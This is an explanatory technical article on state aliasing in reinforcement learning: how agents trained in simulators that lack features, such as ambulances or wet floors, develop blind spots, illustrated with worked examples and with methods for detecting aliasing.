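# State aliasing and the blind spots of agents trained in simulators

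## States, simulators and hidden features

State aliasing occurs when two or more distinct situations in the world share one description, so that an agent working from the description cannot tell them apart. It matters for agents that are trained in a simulator and then used outside it, because a simulator describes the world with a limited list of features, and situations that differ only in something not on the list receive the same description. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driving agent that keeps driving when it should pull over for an ambulance, because its simulator contained no emergency vehicles.

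State aliasing is a topic in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Researchers in the field usually call it perceptual aliasing, a term that goes back to *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991).

### Decision processes

The usual model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, their 1996 survey of the field, build it from the following parts:

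- **States**, S: the situations that can occur.
- **Actions**, A: what the agent can do.
- **Transitions**, T(s, a, s′): the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- **Rewards**, R(s, a): the expected immediate payoff of action a in state s.
- **Discount factor**, γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1: the number by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts for 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29.

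A policy, π, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and keeps to the policy:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The action value is the same quantity for an agent that first takes some particular action a and only then follows the policy:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V^π(s′), summed over the next states s′

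An optimal policy picks an action in every state whose value is highest, assuming optimal choices follow it. Many learning algorithms estimate these action values from experience and then choose the action with the highest estimate.

A process is Markov if what happens next depends only on the current state and action. In such a process, at least one optimal policy is memoryless, meaning that it chooses each action from the current state alone. An agent trained there does not need to learn to remember anything.

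### What a simulator leaves out

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes perfect simulator fidelity as computationally infeasible and lists what builders commonly leave out, including battery behaviour. A motor's torque scales with the battery's voltage, which sags under load and varies with the battery's temperature and age. Simulators rarely model this because the behaviour is highly nonlinear and depends heavily on history. Two robots in the same posture, one with a fresh battery and one with a worn battery, then have the same description, although a rapid movement that works for the first may fall short for the second. Simulators also often omit joint wear, and simulated humans tend to follow predefined motion patterns.

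A simulator may also have the right features but the wrong parameter values, such as a friction coefficient that is too high. Deng, Li and Hanna (2026), in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*, call this parametric mismatch and distinguish it from cases where the simulator has fewer features than the world. Better measurement can fix a parametric mismatch but not a missing feature.

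The real state is the full situation in the world. The agent state is the description the agent acts on, built only from the simulator's features. The state map, φ, gives each real state its agent state, and a hidden feature is a property of the real state that φ drops. Deng and colleagues assume that the engineers know φ, which is reasonable when a robot's software already extracts named quantities such as position and speed. When a neural network has learned its own description of the world, no one has written φ down, and finding out which real states it gives the same agent state is a research problem in itself.

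In an invented example, a delivery cart in a warehouse comes to an aisle that is either clear or blocked, with a floor that is either dry or wet. The simulator has a feature for whether the aisle is blocked but none for whether the floor is wet. The cart can drive fast, drive slowly or wait. Each decision is treated separately (γ = 0), so the value of an action is its reward.

| Real state | Agent state | Share in simulator | Share in deployment | Fast | Slow | Wait |
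|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear, dry | clear | 100% | 95% | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| clear, wet | clear | 0% | 5% | −50 | 6 | 0 |
| blocked, dry | blocked | 100% | 95% | −50 | −5 | 0 |
| blocked, wet | blocked | 0% | 5% | −50 | −5 | 0 |

(Even these "real" states are a shorthand, since they say nothing about the cart's load or the state of its tyres.)

The set of real states that share one agent state is its alias class. The alias class of "clear" contains the clear dry aisle and the clear wet one. The two columns of shares give the state mix, which is how often each member of the class occurs, given the agent state. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, have a formal counterpart, a weight w(s) for each real state s that sums to 1 within each class. The reward of an action in agent state x is then a weighted average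 over the class:

R(x, a) = Σ w(s) R(s, a), summed over every s with φ(s) = x

Many weightings satisfy the definition, and the state map does not determine which is right. A simulator without wet floors amounts to a weighting that puts all the weight on dry floors.

In the simulator, driving fast through a clear aisle earns 10 and driving slowly earns 6, so the cart learns to drive fast. In deployment, its action in real state s is π(φ(s)). Since φ maps the dry and wet aisles to the same agent state, π must choose the same action in both, and the cart drives fast across the wet floor and loses 50. A randomised policy would have the same problem, because it would have to use the same probabilities in both aisles.

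More simulation does not help here. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that when an agent cannot distinguish two states that need different actions, no amount of simulated experience lets it act optimally. Real experience may not help either. Suppose the cart keeps learning in the warehouse with the same features. Driving fast now averages 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 7, which is still more than the 6 for driving slowly, so the cart keeps driving fast and slides on every wet floor. A cart with a floor sensor could slow down only on wet floors and would average 9.8.

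The policy changes only when more than one in fifteen clear aisles is wet. At 10 per cent, driving fast averages 4 points, so the cart learns to drive slowly and the slides stop. But it also crawls across dry floors, losing 4 points each time. Whether that counts as an error depends on what is acceptable in the warehouse. A blind spot is usually defined as an agent state in which the learned action is unacceptable in at least one real state of the alias class. By this definition, "clear" is a blind spot at 5 per cent, but at 10 per cent it is one only if crawling on a dry floor is unacceptable.

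In the "blocked" rows, aliasing does no harm. The cart should wait whether the floor is wet or dry, so it loses nothing by having one description for both. Whitehead and Ballard wrote that perceptual aliasing "can be a blessing or a curse", and their block-stacking task shows how much it can help. A pile may have any number of blocks, but the agent receives only 20 bits at a time, enough for about a million descriptions however large the pile. An agent that kept every difference between piles would have to learn what to do in each one separately. By their test, a merged description is good if every real state it covers has the same value and a single action is optimal in all of them. The values must match because an agent also uses a description's value to decide whether to head for it, and an average over states of unequal value can mislead the agent.

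### How a dropped feature breaks the Markov property

Each of the cart's decisions is independent of the others, so that example doesn't show a further effect of aliasing. Vereecken and colleagues demonstrate it with a deterministic MDP that has five states. From state 1, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. Action a then leads from 2a to state 3, with reward 0, and from 2b to state 4, with reward 1.

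Suppose a state map merges 2a and 2b into a single agent state, 2. The probability that action a in state 2 leads to state 3 is then 1 if the agent arrived by a and 0 if it arrived by b. State 2 alone no longer determines this probability, because the merge discards information that the previous action still carries. The expected reward also depends on the previous action. Both quantities can still be averaged over the two histories, but the averages are not correct for either history.

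The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models such situations. It has the states, actions, transitions and rewards of an MDP, plus a set of observations and a rule that links each state to what the agent observes. The underlying process is still Markov, but the sequence of observations may not be. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a POMDP reduces to an MDP if the observation always gives the full state.

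The same task can therefore be fully observable in training and partially observable afterwards. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) states that in most simulators the observation is the simulated state, while the observation in the real world lacks some of the information. Ramakrishnan and colleagues model the simulator as an MDP and the world as a POMDP. The observations in their POMDP are the simulator's states, and the rule that assigns them is deterministic, so it serves as φ. This can happen even with good sensors. The cart's camera may record the shine on a wet floor, but the policy cannot use that information if the description has no entry for it.

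Memory can help an agent distinguish states that look the same. If the cart skidded in the last aisle, the floor in this one is probably wet too, and a policy that takes the skid into account can slow down. Kaelbling and colleagues regard memory of earlier actions and observations as the only way to act really well across a wide range of partially observable environments. But memory helps only if the past contains a clue, and an agent trained where the current state was always sufficient had no reason to learn to look for one.

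### Systematic and random error

The distinction between systematic and random error comes from measurement. The international vocabulary maintained by the JCGM, a joint committee for metrology, defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, equal to the total error minus the systematic part. The analogy with actions is loose, because random measurement errors generally average out to zero, whereas a wrong action has no sign and one collision does not cancel another. But in both settings, one can repeat the same case and see whether the error recurs.

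For an agent, a systematic error is one that recurs whenever the same hidden condition holds and does not shrink with more training of the same kind. A random error is one whose occurrence, given the agent state, does not depend on the hidden feature. With x for the agent state and h for the hidden feature, an error is random if

P(error | x, h) = P(error | x) for every value of h.

Suppose two carts each make 1,000 trips through clear aisles, 50 of them on wet floors, and each skids 50 times. The first has sound wheels and skids on all 50 wet floors and none of the 950 dry ones. The second has a loose wheel that gives way on one trip in twenty, whatever the floor, so only two or three of its skids are on wet floors. A log that records only agent states shows the same 5 per cent failure rate for both carts in the state "clear". Someone who can see the floor can predict every skid of the first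 cart, but seeing the floor doesn't help predict the second cart's skids. Many real errors fall between these two cases and are more frequent under the hidden condition but not certain.

The same mistake can look random to the agent and fully regular to an observer who sees the hidden feature. In their work on blind spots, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use an overseer who sees the real state and labels the agent's actions as acceptable or unacceptable. The same agent state can receive both labels, which they call "state representation noise", although each label follows strictly from the real state. They also describe blind spots as systematic regions rather than rare instances.

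Statisticians face another form of this problem. They call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from randomness in the process itself and epistemic when it comes from the learner's ignorance of that process. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates how much this distinction depends on the features used to describe the data. In its example, two classes overlap along a single feature, so the class of a case in the overlap looks random. Adding a second feature separates the classes completely, but a learner with more features to fit needs more data. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that further samples of the same kind do not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, while measuring an additional feature can. A million more trips would give the first cart a very accurate estimate of its 5 per cent, but it would still skid on every wet floor.

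Not every merged description produces errors of this sort. "Blocked" covers both wet and dry floors and does no harm, while the effect of "clear" depends on how many floors are wet. An agent with a memory might have coped with either. Each case must be examined to determine which conditions make an aliased agent fail every time the hidden feature returns and which lead only to scattered errors.

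## An ambulance the driving simulator does not represent

Drivers must make way for an ambulance on call, but not for a large white car. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used this example to explain blind spots in 2018 and again in the 2020 journal version. They imagined a simulator with no emergency vehicles. An agent trained there can't tell the ambulance from the car, so it keeps driving in both cases. The agent is hypothetical, and their experiments used two simple video games.

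MIT CSAIL's account of the research, *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, describes a car that also lacks the sensors to tell the two vehicles apart. The policy is the same either way, since it depends only on the description. But programmers can add a missing entry to the simulator, while a missing sensor has to be installed in every car.

### The definition and its quantifier

Ramakrishnan and colleagues call their overseer, who sees the real state, the oracle. It can be a person or a machine with better sensors, and its function A(s, a) is 0 if action a is acceptable in real state s and 1 if it is not. An agent state x is then a blind spot if

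there exists a real state s with φ(s) = x and A(s, π(x)) = 1.

The formula in both papers omits the condition φ(s) = x, although the sentence explaining the formula includes it. Without that condition, one unacceptable outcome anywhere in the world would make x a blind spot.

Even with the condition, a single bad real state is enough to make a description a blind spot, however rare that state is. A description is a blind spot whether it covers one ambulance for every ten white cars or one for every ten million. MIT CSAIL describes a system that acts correctly nine times out of ten in what it perceives as one situation. A majority vote over those ten outcomes would label the situation safe, but by the definition it is a blind spot.

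One reason to leave frequency out of the definition is that nobody knows the mix of states before deployment, and it varies from place to place. A definition that depended on it would give different answers near a hospital and on a country road. But without frequency, the answer depends heavily on which real states are on the list. Almost any stretch of clear road could have a sinkhole about to open in it, and if such states count, nearly every agent state in which a car keeps driving is a blind spot. To decide which blind spots to deal with first, an engineer needs to know how often the bad state occurs and how much harm it does.

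The "there exists" also means that one unacceptable action is enough to prove that an agent state is a blind spot, but no number of acceptable actions can prove that it is safe. If one in 200 large white vehicles is an ambulance, an observer needs to encounter 598 of these vehicles for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one ambulance.

Researchers must also choose which actions count as acceptable. In their experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues accept an action if its value falls short of the best action's value by less than a cutoff, δ. A lenient oracle has a large δ and flags only serious mistakes, while a strict one accepts only the best action.

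### A projection, not a subset

The 2020 version treats the real world as a POMDP and calls what happens to the ambulance perceptual aliasing. It also gives the formula S_agent ⊂ S_real, which makes the agent's states a subset of the real ones. Taken literally, the formula is wrong, because the agent's state "large white vehicle behind" omits some features of the real situation, and many different situations reduce to it. If the agent's states were a subset of the real ones, each would be a complete real situation, and the difficulty would lie in the situations outside the subset.

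The list of features is what forms a subset. Suppose that a real state is a pair (x, h), where x holds the features in the simulator and h holds everything else. Then

φ(x, h) = x.

Mathematicians call this kind of function a projection because it keeps some coordinates and drops the rest. In the 2018 version, many real states map to each simulator state, which is correct.

An agent might recognize a state from outside a familiar set as new, but it can't recognize the ambulance as new, because after the projection the ambulance has the same description as states the agent has met thousands of times. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore warn that an agent's estimates of its own uncertainty are misleading here, and that it makes these mistakes where its confidence is high. *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* (Snyder, 2026) reports that General Motors adds an output to its driving models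 that estimates uncertainty and flags confusing cases for engineers. Such an output could flag an ambulance only if the model's input contained some trace of the siren or the lights, because identical inputs give identical estimates.

### One decision with invented costs

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A car has a large white vehicle close behind it and can continue or pull over. Each encounter is a separate decision with the following penalties.

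| Real state | Agent state | Continue | Pull over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ambulance behind | large white vehicle behind | 100 | 0 |
| white car behind | large white vehicle behind | 0 | 1 |

In the simulator, every large white vehicle is a car. The penalty is 0 for continuing and 1 for pulling over, so the agent learns to continue, which is the right policy there.

Let p be the share of ambulances among the large white vehicles on real roads. The expected cost of continuing is 100p, and the expected cost of pulling over is 1 − p. Pulling over is better when

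1 − p < 100p, which means p > 1/101, or just under 1 per cent.

Below that threshold, continuing is the best the agent can do with its description, even though it blocks every ambulance it meets.

In 10,000 encounters at p = 0.005, the agent meets 50 ambulances and 9,950 cars. It always continues, so it makes 50 errors, one for each ambulance, for a total loss of 5,000. Its overall error rate is 0.5 per cent, which would look respectable in a report, but its error rate for encounters with ambulances is 100 per cent.

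A second car has a siren detector and picks the wrong action in 0.5 per cent of encounters, whatever is behind it. It also makes 50 errors on average, but only 0.5 per cent of the 50 ambulance encounters, or 0.25, are among them. The other 49.75 errors are needless stops. The car handles all 50 ambulances correctly with probability 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent. With a penalty of 100 for each ambulance error and 1 for each needless stop, its average total is 0.25 × 100 + 49.75 × 1 = 74.75. The first car's total penalty is about 67 times as large at the same error rate.

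If the agent learns to pull over instead, the blind spot disappears under an oracle with δ = 10, which accepts a needless stop. A strict oracle rejects needless stops as well as failures to pull over, so the agent state is a blind spot whichever action the agent takes, and only a better description of the state can change this.

### Two parts of the loss

At p = 0.05, continuing incurs an average penalty of 5 per encounter. An agent that recognised ambulances would avoid this penalty entirely. This agent incurs it both because the description has no entry for ambulances and because it learned its policy in a simulator where p was 0.

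Always pulling over loses 0.95 on average at this p. No memoryless policy with the same features can do better, so the missing feature accounts for 0.95 of the agent's loss. The remaining 4.05 comes from the simulator's wrong mix of states. An agent with the same features would have avoided that part of the loss if 5 per cent of the large white vehicles in its simulator had been ambulances.

In general, let C(π) be the expected cost of the learned policy, C_x the lowest cost that any memoryless policy can reach from the agent state, and C_s the lowest cost for a policy that can see the real state. Then

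C(π) − C_s = (C_x − C_s) + (C(π) − C_x).

The first bracket is the loss from the missing feature, and the second is the loss from the wrong state mix. (If training had stopped too early, the second bracket would include that loss as well. Here the agent learned the best policy for its simulator, so there is none.)

| Share p | Cost of continuing | Cost of pulling over | Loss from missing feature | Loss from wrong state mix |
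|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1/101 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.05 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 49.5 |

The loss from the missing feature never exceeds 0.99 and is largest at the threshold, where the agent is least sure which action to prefer. The loss from the state mix is zero up to the threshold, then grows without such a limit, by about one unit for each additional percentage point of ambulances.

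Ramakrishnan and colleagues want the agent to ask a human for help in likely blind spots, and suggest weighing the penalty for asking against the penalty for a mistake. For an agent that already has the best memoryless policy, an answer is worth at most the loss from the missing feature. If asking carries the same penalty as a needless stop, it is never worthwhile in this example, because pulling over protects the ambulance just as well and has a slightly lower average penalty.

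They also prefer asking for help to retraining the policy, because a single new action for both real states could itself bring a large penalty and be dangerous. The strength of this argument depends on the penalty for a needless stop. If it is 1, retraining is clearly worthwhile once p reaches 0.05. On a motorway it might be 20, which would raise the threshold for p from 1/101 to 1/6, so at p = 0.05 the retrained agent would still block ambulances.

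### Clues in the other features

The calculation assumes that nothing else in the description identifies the ambulance, which is often too pessimistic. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving policies for Tartu, Estonia. The perception software on their real car does not distinguish pedestrians from vehicles, so they left object classes out of the simulator's description too. They note that the policy can infer an object's class, if it needs to, from its dimensions or speed. Ramakrishnan and colleagues likewise assume that blind spots correlate with features the agent can observe, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

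If the description includes speed, the one agent state becomes two. Of the 50 ambulances in the 10,000 encounters, 40 approach fast, as do 60 of the 9,950 cars. Ambulances make up 40 per cent of the 100 fast vehicles, so the agent should pull over when a vehicle approaches fast. They make up only about 0.1 per cent of the other 9,900, so otherwise it should continue. The best memoryless policy now has a total penalty of 60 × 1 + 10 × 100 = 1,060, down from 5,000.

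But the agent from the simulator still has a loss of 5,000. It had access to every vehicle's speed during training, but the only fast white vehicles in the simulator were cars in a hurry, so it continues in both agent states. With the speed clue, 3,940 of the loss now comes from the state mix rather than from missing features. The engineers could fix that part by adding ambulances to the simulator, even without a label for them.

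### Randomising does not help here

An agent that cannot tell which action is right might try to hedge by pulling over some of the time. If it pulls over with probability q, its expected cost is

C(q) = 100p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 100p + (1 − 101p)q.

For any given p, the cost is a straight line in q, so its lowest point is at one end. At p = 0.05 the cost is 5 − 4.05q, which is lowest at q = 1, always pulling over. Tossing a coin (q = 0.5) would give a cost of 2.975. At p = 0.005 the cost is 0.5 + 0.495q, which is lowest at q = 0, never pulling over. At p = 1/101 the cost is the same for every q.

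The best fixed action is therefore at least as good as any mixture if p is known and each encounter is a separate task. Mixing can help when an agent meets the same description repeatedly within one task. It can also help when p is unknown and the designer wants to limit the worst case. Pulling over with probability 100/101 keeps the expected loss at about 0.99 for every p, while always pulling over can bring it to 1, so mixing reduces the worst-case loss by about a hundredth of a needless stop.

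### Why simulator tests miss the error

In a simulator test, p is 0, as it was in training. The agent continues past every white car, which is always correct there. A longer test gives the same result because the error cannot occur. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* defines the gap between simulator and world by applying the same performance measure to both. In this example, the gap at p = 0.05 is 5 per encounter, but measuring it requires data from real roads.

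Large driving simulators describe traffic in this reduced way. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy called Gigaflow on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, with copies of the policy controlling all the traffic. Each copy receives the sizes, locations, orientations and velocities of nearby vehicles. The policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents, which Sisask and colleagues describe as collisions and departures from the road. This is impressive evidence of how rarely the policy has such incidents, but it doesn't show whether the policy would make way for an ambulance, because none of its inputs identifies a vehicle as one.

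Testing an agent on a separate benchmark is no safeguard if the benchmark leaves out the same feature. Gigaflow also did very well on Waymax, a simulator that starts from recordings of real traffic, so real ambulances may well have driven through some of its scenes. But *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) lists the changing part of the simulator's state as the position, rotation, velocity and box dimensions of each road user, plus the colours of the traffic lights, so an ambulance in a recording is represented as just another box. Two of the simulator's measures, average distance from the recorded path and progress along the route, compare the agent's driving with the recorded drive. Both could change if a human driver had pulled over and the agent drove on, but harmless differences in driving would change them in the same way. What a benchmark scores also matters. Cusumano-Towner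 and colleagues note that nuPlan, another benchmark based on real recordings, ignores red-light violations.

Better cameras on the real car do not automatically solve the problem. At General Motors, Snyder explains, a policy first practises in an abstract world of boxes without details such as puddles and potholes, and then acts as teacher to a second model that works from sensor data. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, use a similar method and give the training objective. In each simulated state S, the student should match

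π_teacher(O_teacher(S)),

where O_teacher(S) is the teacher's view of S. If that view is the same for an ambulance and a white car, the student receives the same lesson for both, however clearly its own cameras show the flashing lights. It learns to disregard the difference. General Motors does not depend on this step alone. It also runs detailed simulations and is developing a larger model that draws on general knowledge from the internet, either of which could supply the distinction that the teacher lacks.

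The Tartu policies were tested in a simulator that separates two things their training had merged. The city map marks both stop signs and yield signs as stop lines. Yield signs are much more common in Tartu, so Sisask and colleagues treated every stop line as a yield line and set no penalty for driving over one. They then tested the policies in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator that penalises running a stop sign, and watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62 per cent of them, the car had no other vehicle to deal with and drove through as it might at a yield sign. In 24 per cent, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The drives across empty junctions would have drawn no penalty in the training environment, so a test there could not have exposed them.

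Merging the signs was only part of the cause. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines in 63 test scenes, the policy's yielding changed in only one, so it was hardly using the lines. The direct cause was the missing penalty, which Sisask and colleagues had left out mainly because of the merged map entry. Gigaflow committed almost no stop-sign violations on the same benchmarks. Its paper lists a penalty for running stop signs, though Sisask and colleagues find the paper's statements on the subject conflicting.

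Some simulators now distinguish ambulances from other vehicles. The traffic logs in *SIREN-Bench* (2026) have a column that marks the emergency vehicle, alongside its position and speed. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* penalize failing to yield to an emergency vehicle as heavily as running a red light. A single failure to yield on an otherwise faultless drive lowers the penalty factor from 1 to 1/1.4, or about 0.71.

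Adding an ambulance to the test exposes the error, but the agent still needs a way to detect the ambulance and a reason to respond to it. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) presents a driving model with only front cameras, which has inherent difficulty yielding to emergency vehicles that approach from behind. More training data would not let such a model see behind it. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) describes BevAD, a planner with cameras all round, which also did not yield when trained on a smaller dataset. With more data, it learned to make way on a motorway by merging into the slower traffic. The evidence is a set of illustrated drives, not a count of successes, but it fits the division of the loss, since the cameras supplied the missing feature and BevAD began to use it only after more training.

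## A corridor in which two positions look the same

The ambulance was a problem because it never appeared in training and needed a different action from the white car. Aliasing can prevent learning even without either of these conditions. Whitehead and Ballard give the example of a corridor with two positions that an agent can't tell apart. The agent visits both in training, and moving right is best in both, but it still fails to learn to keep moving right.

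The corridor has seven positions, s0 to s6, followed by a goal. The agent starts at s0 and moves one step left or right at a time. Reaching the goal earns 5,000 and ends the trial, and no other move earns anything. With a discount factor of 0.8, a position d steps from the goal has the value

V*(s) = 5,000 × 0.8^(d−1).

The state map gives s2 and s5 the same agent state, x. Always moving right is optimal and doesn't require distinguishing s2 from s5, so the loss from the missing feature, calculated as in the ambulance example, is zero. The problems arise only in learning. The table compares the true values with the estimates of two kinds of learner that follow the optimal path.

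| | s0 | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1,311 | 1,638 | 2,048 | 2,560 | 3,200 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| One-step updates | 1,720 | 2,151 | 2,688 | 1,720 | 2,151 | 2,688 | 5,000 |
| Averaged full returns | 1,311 | 1,638 | 3,024 | 2,560 | 3,200 | 3,024 | 5,000 |

### How the agent learns to turn back

Whitehead and Ballard use one-step Q-learning. After each move, the agent adjusts its estimate of that move's value towards the reward received plus 0.8 times the estimated value of the next state. The agent starts with the optimal policy and follows it 99 per cent of the time while estimating values.

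Leaving aside the few random moves, each trial passes through x twice. The first time, moving right leads to s3, and the second time it leads to s6. The estimate for x therefore settles near the average of the two:

V(x) = ½ × 0.8 × V(s3) + ½ × 0.8 × 5,000

From s3 the agent reaches s4, and from s4 it reaches x again, so V(s4) = 0.8 V(x) and V(s3) = 0.64 V(x). Substituting gives

V(x) = 0.256 V(x) + 2,000, so V(x) = 2,000 / 0.744 ≈ 2,688.

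Then s4 is worth about 2,151 and s3 about 1,720. From s3, the agent can go on to s4 or back to a state worth 2,688, so it goes back once it is free to change its policy. Whitehead and Ballard call the false peak at x an aberrational maximum.

This happens with any discount factor below 1. The state after s4 is x, so a one-step learner values s4 at V(x) times the discount factor, which is less than V(x). It also happens regardless of how often the agent visits s2 and s5, as long as the agent sometimes gets from x to the goal.

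A learner that uses the one-step update assumes that what follows x does not depend on how the agent got there. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, show that this learner is solving a different task, which they call the effective MDP. In the corridor's effective MDP, moving right from x is equally likely to lead to s3 or s6. An agent that lands on s3 there should go back to x and try again, and that plan is worth about 2,353 at s3. But in the real corridor, going left from s3 always leads to s2, and going right from s2 always leads back to s3, so an agent that follows the plan keeps moving between the two and earns nothing.

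The plan does not last because, while the agent shuttles, x stands only for s2 and the estimated value of x falls. Once that value drops below 2,151, continuing from s3 looks better again, so the agent reaches s5 and the value of x rises. Whitehead and Ballard conclude that the system oscillates between policies and never finds a stable one.

### Averaging full returns

An agent can instead wait until the end of each trial and average the discounted rewards it received. Its estimate for x is then (2,048 + 4,000) / 2 = 3,024, while s3 and s4 keep their true values. x is still a false peak because its estimate is higher than the 2,560 at s3, but s4 is now worth 3,200, which is more than x, so the agent goes on.

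That margin depends on the mix of s2 and s5 among visits to x. Suppose each trial starts at a random position from s0 to s6. An agent that keeps moving right passes through s5 from six of the seven starting points but through s2 from only three, so two thirds of its visits to x are at s5. The average rises to 3,349, and an agent that compares the values of neighbouring states would turn back at s3 after all. Recording the full returns of each action separately is safer because they don't depend on the mix at x. From s3, going right returns 2,560, while going left once and then right returns 1,638.

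Whitehead and Ballard's general update rule also allows an intermediate approach, in which the agent observes several rewards before it relies on an estimate. In this corridor, two steps are enough. The estimate for s4 then skips over x to s6 and is correct at 3,200. At s3, going right is estimated at 1,935 and going left at 1,239. The estimate for going right is still too low, but it is correctly ranked above going left.

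### Which merges are harmless

Whitehead and Ballard call an action in an agent state consistent if its optimal value is the same in every real state that the agent state represents. They call the agent state consistent if one of its consistent actions is also the best action in all of those real states. In the corridor, x is inconsistent because moving right, the best action at both s2 and s5, is worth 2,048 at one and 4,000 at the other.

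This condition belongs to a scale of five kinds of merge that Li, Walsh and Littman set out in 2006. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, restates the five kinds and how each affects planning and Q-learning.

| What the merged states share | Policy from planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | optimal | converges to an optimal policy |
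| Action values under every policy | optimal | converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal action values | optimal | converges to an optimal policy |
| Best action and its value | optimal | may not converge, but the actions it prefers are optimal |
| Best action only | can be suboptimal | can converge to a suboptimal policy |

A consistent agent state meets the condition in the fourth row. The corridor's x meets only the last one.

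*A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (El Asri and Trischler, 2019) reproduces a maze from McCallum's 1996 thesis in which aliasing leads an agent to choose the worse of two routes. From state x3, going right gives a reward of −0.5 and leads to x1, while going left gives −0.7 and leads to x2. Going right is the best next move from either state, and earns 0.7 from x1 and 1 from x2. The best plan is therefore to go left and then right, for a total of 0.3. But if x1 and x2 have the same description, the agent gives them the same value and chooses its move at x3 by the immediate reward alone. It goes right both times and earns 0.2.

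Unlike the corridor agent, this one settles into always going right from x3. It then encounters the shared description only at x1, so its estimate of 0.7 is correct for every visit. Because it goes right, it rarely sees evidence that this choice is a mistake, and it would find the higher reward only by occasionally exploring to the left.

Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, credit McCallum with the point that the distinctions needed to represent the best policy may not be enough to learn it. They still find a use for merging states when only the best action is preserved. In their taxi task, the passenger's destination doesn't affect the best move until the passenger is aboard, though it affects how much the trip is worth. They let the agent ignore the destination inside a self-contained routine for that part of the task, while the part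 of the agent that chooses between routines and ordinary actions keeps the full description. If ignoring the destination is a mistake somewhere, the agent can learn not to use the routine there.

A neural network can also merge states harmfully even when given a complete description of them. El Asri and Trischler gave recurrent networks the exact state of the three-state maze and trained them with REINFORCE, a method that adjusts action probabilities directly. Without any aid to exploration, two common types of network failed in 14 and 10 of 50 runs. Every failed run ended in the policy of an agent that can't tell x1 from x2. When they changed the rewards so that x1 and x2 needed different actions, failures fell to 0 and 4. In a version where each action consisted of two symbols, the network failed in 46 of 50 runs when the best actions matched and in 5 when they differed. Training for the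 right action apparently did little to make the networks distinguish two states that shared it. Two simpler networks without recurrence never failed.

Real merges rarely match exactly. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound for merged states whose optimal action values differ by at most ε. The policy learned from the merged description loses no more than

2ε × R_max / (1 − γ)²,

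where R_max is the largest reward. With γ = 0.8 and rewards of at most 1, this is 50ε. No policy can be worth more than 5 under those conditions, so the guarantee is already empty at ε = 0.1. Rescaled to a reward of 1, the values at s2 and s5 differ by 0.39.

### Signs of aliasing in training data

The corridor agent visits both s2 and s5, so its experience contains contradictions. Once the one-step estimates have settled, each move right from s2 turns out 1,312 worse than the estimated value of x, and each move right from s5 turns out 1,312 better. These errors cancel, so the estimate stops changing, but more training doesn't reduce their spread.

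In *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies*, Jodogne and Piater (2007) use this spread to decide where an agent needs to distinguish more states. Their program starts by treating all camera images as one state. It then computes the one-step errors in a database of experience. Wherever the variance of the errors within a class of images exceeds a threshold, it searches for a visual feature that separates high errors from low ones. In a simulated maze with a patterned floor, the program selected 200 of 2,298 possible features and found the right move everywhere.

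Jodogne and Piater note that spread alone doesn't prove aliasing, because a random environment also produces it. If moving right from x were a coin toss, the errors would look the same. Their program therefore splits a class only if the errors with and without the feature differ significantly in a statistical test.

The recent past can serve the same purpose as a new feature. An agent that reaches x from s1 will move on to s3, and one that reaches it from s4 will move on to s6, so knowing the previous state removes all uncertainty about the next one. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases a test on this idea. One model makes predictions from the current observation and action, and a second checks whether earlier observations help predict the first model's errors.

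Allen and colleagues test for state aliasing by comparing just two value estimates, one from a one-step method and one from a full-return method. The estimates agree in every MDP, including one with real coin tosses, but almost always disagree in a broad class of partially observable tasks. At x, they are 2,688 and 3,024. Allen and colleagues call this gap the λ-discrepancy, and an agent can compute it without knowing what the hidden states are or how many there are.

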